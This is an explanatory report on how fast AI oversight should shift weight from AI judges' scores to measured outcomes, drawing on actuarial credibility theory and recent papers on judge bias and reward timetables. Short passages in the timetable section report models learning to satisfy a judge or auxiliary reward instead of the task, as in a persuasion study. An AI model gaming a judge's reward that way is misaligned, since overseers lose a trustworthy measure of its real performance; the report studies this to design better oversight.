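# How fast oversight should shift from AI judges' estimates to measured outcomes

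## Judges, outcomes and the actuary's weighting problem

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's behaviour in place of a human or a real result. Developers use judges to train AI systems, compare them and monitor them in use. The alternative is to wait for an outcome, which is a measured result of the behaviour, such as a passed software test, a reopened support ticket or a company's financial loss. A judge gives a score in seconds, but its scores may be consistently too high or too low. Outcomes are right on average, but they arrive late and each one depends a good deal on chance. As outcomes accumulate, it makes sense to give them more weight and the judge less, but it is harder to decide how fast. A developer could set the weights by the evidence gathered so far, follow a timetable fixed in advance, or keep the judge and correct it against a sample of outcomes. Insurance actuaries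 have worked on a very similar problem, called credibility theory, since 1914.

### What judges and outcomes cost

The most common AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. Other judges give a single answer a numerical score. A reward model, which supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, is typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists reward-model training, content moderation and industrial quality assurance among the current uses of LLM judges. Organisations use them largely because generative systems produce work far faster than people can check it, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*.

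Judging is also cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts for five current LLM judges, which took roughly three to six seconds per verdict. Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, cost $0.02 to $0.20 per thousand. At those prices, a developer can score every attempt in a training run. A judge can also score a plan before anyone carries it out, when there is no outcome to measure.

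ICML's *RLxF*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop on training from "world feedback", lists outcomes as varied as energy use, system latency, economic return, health indicators and market responses, and describes such signals as noisy, delayed and partially observed. A customer may reopen a support ticket after a good reply, for an unrelated reason. An investment takes months to succeed or fail. Somebody also has to let the action happen, bear the consequences if it was a bad one, and measure them. Asking people for their verdict is quicker, but verdicts are noisy too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers.

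### Bias and noise

Suppose the thing to value, here called an item, is a type of action that succeeds 70% of the time, so its true value θ is 0.7. One success-or-failure outcome, Y, has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46, which makes a single outcome a very imprecise estimate of θ. More data reduces this noise. The average of 100 independent outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.046, and the average of 400 has one of 0.023.

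Suppose a judge's score J is 0.10 too high on every item. A developer who asks it about the same action a hundred times and averages the scores will remove most of the variation between calls, but the result will be a precise 0.80 that is still 0.10 too high. This shared error is the judge's bias, b. Most judges will also make errors specific to each item, scoring some too high and others too low, with variance τ². These errors cancel in an average over many items, but repeating the question about a single item doesn't reduce them.

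Several known biases of LLM judges are of this persistent kind. Position bias is the best documented. Awuni and colleagues gave judges from four older open-weight model families every pair of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Noise alone cannot explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. For the Gemma 2 family, the rate was 78.8%. The judges also favored answers from their own model family, giving them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did.

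Lukassen and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more directly. They sent each original prompt twice, measured the share of verdicts that changed on repetition, and subtracted it from the share that changed when the answers swapped positions. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for the five from 2026. The best-known bias, position bias, has therefore nearly disappeared from current LLM judges. Length bias has reversed, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers and the 2026 judges mark them down, even when the padded answer is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the size of the effect also differs between model families, and a correction fitted to one provider's models may not transfer to another's. An estimate of an old judge's bias is therefore weak evidence about a new judge.

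Even a judge that can tell good work from bad can misjudge the overall level of quality. Chen and colleagues had five LLMs approve or reject recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied the detail in the attached account of how they had been checked. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But as the detail increased, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and asking it again would have produced more rejections.

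### One client and a class-wide rate

An insurer pricing a workplace accident policy for a machine shop must choose between the class rate, which is based on claims from all machine shops, and the shop's own short record, which looks better. If every shop pays the class rate, the safe ones subsidise the dangerous ones and may leave for a competitor. But if the insurer prices each shop on its own record, a shop that has been lucky so far pays nothing, and, as the textbook chapter *Credibility* observes, the insurer is no longer sharing risk at all.

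In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), Albert Mowbray proposed a threshold for how many workers an insurer had to observe to get a dependable pure premium, the part of the price that pays for claims. He called a pure premium dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen margin of the true value. Rarer events required more observations. For a 90% chance of being within 10%, an insurer had to observe 4,605 workers for temporary disability, which happened to about 5.5% of them, and 448,264 for fatal accidents, which happened to 0.06%. Mowbray added that the result held only while conditions stayed the same.

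The standard that actuaries came to use most is tighter, at 5%, and counts claims instead of workers. Mahler and Dean (2001), in their own *Credibility*, derive it as follows. Let the insurer expect n claims in a period, arriving independently of one another at a steady rate (a Poisson process). The count then has mean n and standard deviation √n. A miss of 5% is 0.05n claims, which is 0.05√n standard deviations. On a normal curve 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the insurer needs 0.05√n = 1.645. That gives

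n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

For homeowners who file 0.04 claims per house each year, this comes to about 27,000 house-years. The 90% and the 5% are conventions. Requiring 95% certainty raises the number of claims needed to 1,537, and requiring 99% certainty of being within 1% raises it to 66,349.

A client with 1,082 claims or more has full credibility, and its own record sets the rate. Below that, actuaries blend:

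estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class rate,

where Z, the credibility weight, lies between 0 and 1. In this tradition Z is the square root of n/n_F, with n_F the number needed for full credibility. The square root comes from the way averages behave. The average of a short record swings more than that of a long one, in proportion to 1/√n, and multiplying it by √(n/n_F) cuts its swing to exactly what a full-sized record would show. If 1,000 carpenters earn full credibility, 100 carpenters get a weight of 32%. Actuaries call the method limited fluctuation credibility, which is a fair description: it limits how far chance can push the price around.

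It also leaves out the quality of the class rate. An insurer would demand the same 1,082 claims whether the machine shops in the class were nearly identical or had almost nothing in common. When the shops differ that much, the class rate is a poor guide to any one of them, and even a shop's own limited record might be a better one.

### From Whitney to Bühlmann

Albert Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), took the class rate into account when deciding how much weight to give a shop's own record. He argued that if all machine shops had the same true hazard, a shop's good record could only be luck. The more their true hazards differ, the more likely an unusual record reflects an unusual shop. The weight should therefore depend on how much experience the shop has, how hazardous the work is, how closely the shops in the class cluster around its average, and how reliable the class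 rate is.

Whitney treated the shop's true hazard as an unknown quantity scattered normally around the class hazard, and looked for its most probable value in light of both records. The exact solution is a cubic equation. A simpler approximation puts the answer at the centre of gravity of the two estimates, each weighted by its precision, and after a further simplification suggested by a colleague, W. W. Greene, the weight on the shop's own experience became

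z = Pn / (Pn + K),

where P is the class hazard and n the number of workers, so that Pn is the number of accidents to expect. Unlike the square-root rule, this never quite reaches 1. It passes one half when the expected accidents equal K. As for K itself, Whitney wrote that in practice it "must be determined by judgment."

American insurers used formulas of this kind for some fifty years before anyone gave them a firm mathematical basis. According to the Swiss actuaries' association's own history (SAV, 2023), Swiss Re asked Hans Bühlmann in the 1960s, when he was a young actuary about to spend time in the United States, to find out whether mathematics could be useful outside life insurance. He reported that it could, and in 1967 he published *Experience Rating and Credibility*. The paper drops the assumption that the clients in a class are alike but still assumes that each client is stable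 over time.

The result follows from a short calculation. Let v be the variance of a single observation around the client's own true mean, averaged over clients, and let a be the variance of the true means across the class. The average of n observations misses the client's true mean with expected squared error v/n. The class average misses it with expected squared error a. Since the two errors are uncorrelated, the blend has expected squared error

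Z² · v/n + (1 − Z)² · a.

This is smallest when Z · v/n = (1 − Z) · a, and solving for Z gives

Z = n / (n + K), with K = v / a.

K is the noise in one observation divided by the squared error of the class rate, so it equals the number of observations whose average is as accurate as the class rate. Noisy claims make K large, which slows the shift, while large differences between clients in a class make K small and speed it up.

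Bühlmann's formula gives the best estimate that is linear in the data, whatever the shape of the distributions. A full Bayesian calculation, which updates a complete probability distribution over the client's true mean, could do better, but Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, note that it is generally intractable, which is why Bühlmann settled for the linear approximation. In some cases the linear formula is just as good. For yes-or-no events whose probability follows a beta distribution across the class (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the Bayesian calculation also gives the client's data a weight of exactly the form n/(n + K).

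In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the formula to records of unequal size by replacing n with a measure of exposure such as payroll. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) still uses a version of it to price group life insurance. The formula also requires an estimate of the variance between clients. Where an insurer had no data for that estimate, Bühlmann (1966), in a colloquium paper also titled *Experience Rating and Credibility*, accepted "informed underwriting judgment", arguing that insurers had never managed without such judgment.

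The textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* prices one small client by both methods. An employer buys dental insurance for its young male staff. Over three years it has 30 employee-years of experience at an average cost of $593.33, while the insurer's general rate is $700. Under limited fluctuation, with a standard deviation of $200 and the usual requirement of a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true mean, full credibility takes 123 observations. So Z = √(30/123) = 0.494, and the premium is $647.31, about halfway between the employer's average and the general rate.

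The chapter's example of Bühlmann's method has four types of employer, with average costs from $400 to $800. The variance within a type averages 52,224 and the variance of the four means is 20,158, so K, their ratio, is only 2.59. Thirty observations earn a weight of 30/32.59 = 0.92, and the premium drops to $601.81. The employer's record is the same in both calculations, but limited fluctuation doesn't account for how much employers differ from one another. In this market they differ so much that three observations of one employer are already a better guide to its costs than the general rate.

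### The judge in place of the class rate

Credibility theory carries over to AI oversight if the judge stands where the class rate stood and outcomes stand where the claims stood.

| Insurance | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| the client | the item: a policy, a skill, a prompt, a type of action |
| the client's true expected cost | the item's true value, θ |
| the class rate | the judge's score, J |
| the client's claims | measured outcomes, Y |
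| variance of one claim record around the client's mean | outcome noise, σ² |
| squared error of the class rate for this client | the judge's mean squared error, from b and τ² together |

A judge has one advantage over a class rate, which is the same for every machine shop. The judge reads each item, so it can tell items in the same class apart.

The analogy between a judge's scores and the class rate is imperfect because the class rate is an average of real claims. It therefore comes out about right over the class as a whole, even when it is wrong for most members. Actuaries work to keep it that way. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), in a worked case, adjusts the class figure slightly so that the individual estimates add up to the total losses, which moves two clients' estimates from 0.914 and 0.388 to 0.921 and 0.394. An LLM judge can produce scores without having seen a single outcome of the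 kind it is predicting, and then nothing forces their average to match the average result. The difference is one of degree, since Whitney admitted that many class rates rested on too little experience and had been "supplemented by judgment". But a judge's scores could always share an error across all items, and Bühlmann's K, as defined above, has no term for it.

The dental example contains a small case of this. The four types of employer average $606.17, so the general rate of $700 is about $94 too high for this population. The denominator of K includes only the variance between the types, 20,158. Adding the square of the offset, 8,805, gives the full squared error of the $700 rate, 28,963, and lowers K from 2.59 to 1.80 (worked out here from the chapter's figures). This hardly changes the premium for the employer with 30 observations, which falls from $601.81 to $599.38. With only three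 observations, the weight on the employer's own claims would rise from 0.54 to 0.62.

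## Weighting by accumulated evidence

One way to set the weights is by the evidence gathered so far. The average of the measured outcomes becomes more accurate only as new outcomes arrive, so weight should move away from the judge only then, regardless of how much time has passed.

### The best weight for a judge

Bühlmann's formula is a special case of a rule for averaging estimates. Venter's *Credibility Theory for Dummies* shows that the weighted average of two independent estimates of a quantity is most accurate when each estimate's weight is proportional to the reciprocal of its expected squared error. One of the estimates can be a judge's score instead of a figure from insurance claims, as long as the score's expected squared error includes the bias it shares across items. This report's derivation for a judge follows the same steps as Bühlmann's.

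The expected squared error of the judge's score J is b² + τ², from its shared bias and its item-level errors. That of the average of n outcomes is σ²/n. If the outcomes get weight Z and the judge 1 − Z, and their errors are independent, the blend has

mean squared error = (1 − Z)²(b² + τ²) + Z²σ²/n.

This is smallest where Z · σ²/n = (1 − Z)(b² + τ²), which gives

Z = n / (n + K), with K = σ² / (b² + τ²).

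K is again a break-even point, here the number of outcomes whose average is as accurate as the judge's estimate. Substituting the best Z into the error formula gives a mean squared error of σ²/(n + K), the same as averaging n + K outcomes without a judge. The judge's estimate therefore improves accuracy as much as K extra outcomes would, and it is available before the first real outcome arrives.

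Suppose again that the action succeeds 70% of the time, so σ² = 0.21, and that the judge scores everything 0.10 too high. If the judge's item-level errors also have a standard deviation of 0.10, then τ² = 0.01 and K = 0.21/(0.01 + 0.01) = 10.5. If the judge gives the action 0.80, the blended estimate is 0.75 after seven of the first ten attempts succeed, and 0.71 after 70 of the first 100 succeed.

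The blend keeps a share 1 − Z of the judge's bias, or bK/(n + K). The table shows this remaining bias for this judge, along with the typical error (root mean squared error) of the blend and of the outcomes alone.

| Outcomes, n | Weight on outcomes, Z | Remaining bias | Typical error, blend | Typical error, outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.141 | none available |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.458 |
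| 10 | 0.49 | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.145 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.0095 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0010 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Blending helps most at around ten outcomes, when the two sources are about equally accurate and the blend is clearly better than either. By 100 outcomes, the judge's estimate adds almost nothing. Once n is well above K, the remaining bias falls in proportion to 1/n, while the noise in the outcomes falls only as 1/√n. At ten outcomes, the bias is about 70% as large as the noise the outcomes contribute, and at 100 it is less than a quarter as large.

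The b² term in the formula is for a bias when the developer can guess its size but not its direction. A developer who knew that the judge scored 0.10 too high would do better to subtract 0.10 from every score. Only the item-level error would then remain, and K would rise to 21.

### Count and calendar

Items rarely collect outcomes at the same speed. Suppose that after a month an agent has used one skill 300 times and another three times. With the judge above, the first skill's outcomes should get a weight of 0.97 and the second's 0.22. A rule that gave both a weight of one half because a month had passed would give the first skill's outcomes too little weight and the second's too much. The typical error for the common skill would be 0.072 instead of the achievable 0.026. For the rare skill it would be 0.150, which is worse than the 0.141 from using the judge alone.

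Driverless taxis are a real example of this unevenness. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calculated Bühlmann–Straub weights for Waymo's crash record in four US cities, using 648 crashes over about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The four-city average, 5.59 crashes per million miles, stands in for the class rate.

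| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Phoenix's own record received four times the weight of Austin's, even though the observation period was the same for every city. These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix had too few miles for its own record to count for half. Austin's blended crash rate is level with that of Los Angeles, although its own rate looks alarming.

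### Better judges keep their weight for longer

K has the judge's squared error in its denominator, so halving the judge's errors quadruples K. If both b and the standard deviation of the item-level errors fall from 0.10 to 0.05, K rises from 10.5 to 42, and it takes 378 observations instead of 95 for outcomes to reach a weight of 0.9. If both instead double from 0.10 to 0.20, K drops to about 2.6 and 24 observations are enough. A developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one should therefore slow the shift to outcomes.

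Jang shows the same effect with predictions for cities that were not in the data. The 95% range was narrower for Denver (0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles) than for Miami (0.05 to 11.3). Jang then supposed that each city recorded three crashes in its first million miles. Denver's estimate nearly doubled, from 0.98 to 1.76, while Miami's less certain estimate roughly tripled, from 0.68 to 2.13.

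Judges seem to improve as their underlying models get stronger. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on one benchmark and found that the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the larger MiniMax models. These figures suggest that K is larger for the stronger models, but we can't calculate K from them because a flip rate doesn't convert directly into a squared error.

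A drawback of the rule is that a better judge can leave more bias in the blend. After 100 outcomes, the better judge in the example (K = 42) leaves a bias of 0.015, while the original leaves 0.0095. The total error is still smaller with the better judge, at 0.038 against 0.044, because it removes more noise than it adds bias. If a judge has a huge bias, little of it remains in the blend after many outcomes, provided the developer knows roughly how large the bias is. With b = 0.5 and the same item-level error, K is only 0.8, and the bias left after 100 outcomes is 0.004.

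Accepting some bias to reduce noise makes sense when estimating one item, but it can cause large errors when a developer combines many. Suppose an agent has 1,000 skills with ten outcomes each, and the developer wants their average success rate. Noise largely cancels over 1,000 skills, but the bias remains because the skills share it. With the original judge, the average of the blended estimates would be 0.051 too high, while the plain average of all the outcomes would typically be off by less than 0.005. The best weights for each skill are therefore poor for the average, so the developer should leave the judge out of that calculation or correct its bias first.

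### The judge as a stock of imaginary outcomes

The Bayesian version of the rule for success-or-failure outcomes gives a convenient way to enter a judge's score. The developer describes what is known about θ before any outcomes with a beta distribution, whose two parameters α₀ and β₀ act as counts of imaginary successes and failures, or pseudo-counts. After S successes in n real attempts, the updated estimate is

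(α₀ + S) / (α₀ + β₀ + n).

This is the credibility blend in another notation. The total number of pseudo-counts, α₀ + β₀, corresponds to K, and the fraction that are successes, α₀/(α₀ + β₀), corresponds to J. The developer enters a judge's score by setting α₀ = K × J and β₀ = K × (1 − J). A score of 0.80 with K = 10.5 becomes 8.4 imaginary successes and 2.1 imaginary failures. Adding seven real successes and three real failures gives 15.4/20.5 ≈ 0.75, as before.

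Game-playing programs used learned evaluations in a similar way well before LLM judges existed. *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, by Gelly and Silver, describes a Go program that chose moves by playing out many simulated games. In one version, the search used a value function learned in advance as prior knowledge, so the program had an estimate of a move's value before it had simulated many games with that move.

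Pseudo-counts also show a weakness of the rule, which is that Z depends on how many outcomes have arrived but not on what they were. Suppose a skill starts with a judge's score of 0.80, worth 10.5 pseudo-counts, and then fails every time. The estimate stays above 0.45 until the ninth failure in a row. If the beta distribution were right, the chance of nine straight failures would be about one in 5,600, so a sensible observer would start to doubt the judge much earlier. A prior that allowed for an occasional wildly wrong score would let the estimate fall faster, but the formula would no longer be as simple.

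### Evidence weighting in AI agents

No published work appears to apply credibility theory to AI judges, but in several recent systems the weight given to an estimate depends on the number of results. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) describes an agent that uses an LLM to propose actions with confidence scores, then adjusts those scores using records of past attempts. The adjustment is smaller when there are few records. The agent also uses two estimates of an action's worth, one from single steps and one from longer blocks of steps, and gives the single-step estimate less weight as block records accumulate.

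The medical system in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) does something similar with human checks. An LLM decides whether a change in a patient's drugs starts a new line of treatment, and clinicians confirm or reverse some of its decisions. Confidence in each decision starts from a prior based on how often that kind of change starts a new line, then rises quickly where clinicians keep resolving similar cases the same way and the LLM agrees with them.

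*Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system most similar to the rule derived above. The system maintains an agent's skills, which are written procedures the agent reuses across tasks, without changing the LLM. After each task, an external check records success or failure, and the system updates its estimate of the skill's success rate. It retires a skill that has failed at least three times if the estimate is below 0.45, and adds a specific fix once the same kind of failure has occurred twice. It can also shorten the text of a skill that has at least three results and an estimate of 0.72 or more.

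The prior is one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. In this report's terms, every skill starts with a score of 0.5 and K = 2, so the prior doesn't reflect any judgement of the particular skill. It still prevents rash conclusions, because after a single failure the estimated success rate is one third, while the raw rate is zero.

Wu and colleagues worked out when such a prior improves on the raw success rate. With one outcome, it lowers the expected squared error for any skill whose true success rate lies between 0.092 and 0.908. With many outcomes the range narrows towards 0.146 to 0.854. Outside the range the score of 0.5 is so far from the truth that the raw rate does better. The same comparison for a judge's score (worked out here) says that the blend is more accurate than the outcomes alone whenever

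(J − θ)² ≤ σ²(2/K + 1/n).

With K = 10.5 and ten outcomes, the judge can be wrong by as much as 0.25 on an item and still help. With very many outcomes, the limit falls to 0.20, which is well above the judge's typical error of 0.14.

The researchers used 40 financial reasoning tasks from the RealFin-Bench benchmark to compare Bayesian-Agent with a version that used raw success rates. They used two DeepSeek models and two harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks.

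| Harness | Model | With the prior | Raw success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-Agent's own | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Bayesian-Agent's own | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GenericAgent | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| GenericAgent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The differences on the system's own harness are too large to be chance, but they overstate what the prior achieved. With no skill updating, the same harness solved 25 tasks with Flash and 26 with Pro. Bayesian-Agent therefore gained only three tasks with Flash and two with Pro, which could easily be chance. Most of the gap arose because the raw-rate version did much worse than leaving the skills alone. Its runs often stopped before producing a valid output file, and they used about 4 million tokens each, compared with 10 or 11 million. The experiment is therefore stronger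 evidence that acting on raw rates from a handful of results is harmful than that the prior helps.

The paper's larger headline gains come from a mode that reruns only the tasks the agent failed at first. This mode raised Flash's score from 45% to 65% on RealFin-Bench with GenericAgent. But rerunning only failures can't lower a score, and the agent would probably pass some of those tasks on a second attempt anyway. Results were less consistent when the system updated its skills while working through all the tasks. Accuracy rose from 80% to 95% on one benchmark and fell from 90% to 85% on another.

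Wu and colleagues also changed the order of the tasks. The order of successes and failures doesn't affect the formula's estimate, but an early failure can lead the system to rewrite a skill, which changes later results. The evidence about a skill therefore depends partly on decisions the system made from earlier evidence. Reordering the tasks had a small effect here, moving the score on RealFin-Bench from 28 to 27.

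### Slower curves

The judge's share of the weight is 1 − Z = K/(n + K), which is close to K/n once n is large. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, points out that this makes credibility an early example of a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and the remaining error. In machine learning, researchers measure how fast error falls and often find that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α, with α below 1. Richman suggests a generalised credibility curve that allows for this:

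Z = n^α / (n^α + K^α).

Setting α = 1 gives Bühlmann's formula. For any α, the weight is one half at n = K, and α controls how quickly the weight changes on either side of that point. With K = 10.5 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.49 after ten outcomes but only 0.76 after 100. It reaches 0.9 after about 850 outcomes, compared with 95 under Bühlmann's formula.

Whether to use a smaller α depends on how quickly the error of the outcome-based estimate falls as outcomes accumulate. For a plain average of n independent outcomes, the squared error falls exactly as 1/n, so α = 1 is right and a lower value would rely on the judge for too long. If the squared error fell as 1/n^α instead, as it might if a developer trained a model on the outcomes to predict the value of new items, the inverse-error rule would lead to the generalised curve (this report's own derivation). In Richman's own experiment on motor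 insurance, the gap between the best family of models and its estimated minimum error shrank with an exponent of 0.409, so each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the remaining gap. A developer would have to measure a separate exponent for an AI system's outcomes, because this one describes only those models on that portfolio.

### What the rule assumes

The formula lets Z approach 1 because it assumes outcomes are right on average. A test suite that misses a certain kind of bug will pass code with that bug however many times a developer runs it. Venter gives a version of the formula for records with an error that more data doesn't remove. If the outcomes share such an error with a typical size of 0.05, Z in the running example never rises above 0.89, and after 100 outcomes it is 0.81 instead of 0.90.

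The outcomes must also be independent. Jang estimated the noise in each city's Waymo crash record from its actual variation between quarters and software versions. If crashes were independent events at a steady rate in each city, the variance of this noise would be about 25 times smaller, K would be around 0.7 million miles instead of 56 million, and Austin's own record would get a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.12 (calculated here from the city totals). A hundred support tickets caused by the same outage likewise provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

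The judge's errors may also be related to errors in the outcomes, for example if the judge reads the same flawed test results that later count as the outcome. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which blends two learned estimates to train language agents, does not assume that errors are independent. It sets an upper bound on the blend's noise by adding standard deviations, whereas independent errors would allow adding variances. In the running example, this gives a typical error of at most 0.143 at ten outcomes. That is about the same as the error from the judge or the outcomes alone, so in the worst case blending would gain nothing.

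For similar reasons, a developer can't multiply K by adding more judges. The jury experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that judges' votes were not independent, and that mixing model families didn't fix this when all the judges used the same prompt. Even if their item-level errors cancelled completely, any bias they shared would remain, so K in the running example could rise from 10.5 to at most 21.

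The developer also needs a value for K, and a single value may not suit every item. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) argues that in commercial insurance, using one K for all clients gives too little weight to the record of a stable delivery fleet and too much to that of a volatile manufacturer. When outcomes are recorded as success or failure, the noise σ² depends on θ. An action that succeeds 98% of the time has σ² of about 0.02, so for a judge with the same squared error as before, K is about 1 instead of 10.5.

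A squared-error rule with fixed weights also works poorly for some kinds of outcome. Most financial losses are small and a few are enormous, so Venter warns that a weighted average can be badly wrong for items with low expected losses. One remedy is to blend the logarithms of the losses, convert back, and then adjust the result upward because it comes out too low.

Finally, n counts outcomes of the same item, assessed by the same judge. Jang notes that each new software release can change how a driverless car behaves, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The formula as it stands would count miles from both versions equally.

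## Lowering the judge's weight on a fixed timetable

A developer can also lower the judge's weight on a timetable set before the run begins. The weight then depends only on how many training steps have passed (a step is usually one update of the model), so it falls at the same rate whether many outcomes have been measured or none. Such timetables are common in reinforcement learning, where developers often add a frequent but imperfect signal from a model to a rare reward for real success.

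### Linear, exponential and floored timetables

A linear timetable subtracts the same amount from the weight at every step until none is left. An exponential one multiplies the weight by the same factor at every step, so the weight shrinks quickly at first and never quite reaches zero. Either can have a floor, a minimum below which the weight doesn't fall. *DataMaster* (2026), which describes a system that automates AI research on training data, gives both formulas:

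linear: w = max(w₀ − d·t, f)

exponential: w = max(w₀·γᵗ, f)

For a judge, w would be its weight (1 − Z in the earlier notation), w₀ the starting weight, t the step, d the amount subtracted, γ the factor and f the floor. *DataMaster* applies the formulas to a term that controls exploration, but the arithmetic is the same. With the paper's default factor of 0.99, the weight halves every 69 steps and takes 229 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

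Cosine and sigmoid timetables keep the weight near its starting value at first, then lower it smoothly. The table compares examples of each curve, all starting at or very near 1.

| Timetable | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, zero at step 200 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine, zero at step 200 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, centred on step 100 with a scale of 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
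| Exponential, halving every 50 steps | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| The same with a floor of 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*PhysEDA* (2026), which trains models to lay out computer chips, lowers the weight along a cosine curve because the curve stays almost flat for the first quarter of training and avoids an abrupt end. A timetable can also start low. In *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026), an agent learns an extra reward from a map of the situations it has visited. The map covers little at first, which biases the reward, so the reward's weight starts at zero, rises to one, stays there and then returns to zero.

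### The case for a timetable

A timetable takes one line of code and one or two settings. It produces the same weights in every run, which makes results easier to reproduce and compare. Unlike the evidence rule, it doesn't need a count of outcomes for each item or a value for K, which depends on estimates of the judge's error and the outcome noise. The developer can also budget for judging in advance, because the judge isn't needed once its weight reaches zero.

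People who lower the judge's weight on a fixed timetable mostly justify it by what happens early in training. Many of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per group, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups, compared with 6% of groups for a model that succeeds 30% of the time. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that before training, a small Qwen2.5 model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics collection and 82.9% in a harder one. A judge can still rank failed attempts, so the model has something to learn from until successes become common.

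Early guidance can greatly shorten training. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), an LLM guided an agent until episode 64 as it learned to defend a simulated computer network. The guided agent started with an average reward of about 55, compared with about 25 for an agent learning alone, and settled on a good policy roughly 4,500 episodes sooner.

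The same users want the guidance to end because a model may learn to satisfy the guide instead of doing the task. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) gives a bonus for correct answers that resemble an expert's. To avoid "long-term over-reliance", it multiplies the bonus by 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run, so the bonus falls to zero by the end.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows both dangers with constant weights. The researchers trained a model to persuade a simulated person, played by another LLM. The main reward depended on both whether the person accepted a proposal and a judge's score for the whole conversation. After each turn, the researchers also asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal, and gave the model a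 larger extra reward if the probability of "yes" rose.

In three runs, the extra reward had a constant weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. After 60 steps, the models won full acceptance in 21.7%, 52.5% and 25.0% of 120 new scenarios, respectively. With no extra reward, a growing share of groups had identical outcomes, so the model could learn nothing from them. With a weight of 1, the model at its best raised the simulated person's answers as far as the most successful model did, but won full acceptance in only 30.0% of scenarios. Each weight had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. A timetable is meant to avoid this compromise by using a high weight while the model can learn little from outcomes and a low one afterwards.

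### Timetables in use

The closest published case to a judge on a timetable comes from He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several searches. The outcome was the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, worth up to 1 point. A separate LLM judged the quality of the reasoning, with a weight of 0.6, and whether the model had found enough information, with a weight of 0.3. A further reward, also with a weight of 0.3, went to answers that the model corrected on reflection. The researchers feared that the model would chase these extra rewards and neglect accuracy, so they multiplied all three by

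a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T) / 10)).

This factor stays close to 1 for most of training, then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within 44 steps, passing one half when 90% of the steps are complete. Before that drop, the judge could therefore contribute almost as much to the reward as the outcome.

The late drop gave the best or second-best result on all four test sets. A linear decline did worst, with 2.35 percentage points fewer exactly correct answers on average, and He and colleagues suspect that it removed the extra rewards too early. Constant weights were fairly stable but fell short of the best results. Each test set had only 125 to 500 questions, so gaps of this size could partly be due to chance. Removing the judge's reasoning score lowered results by about 5 points, and removing its score for sufficient information lowered them by about 8, so having the judge seems to have mattered more than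 which timetable was used.

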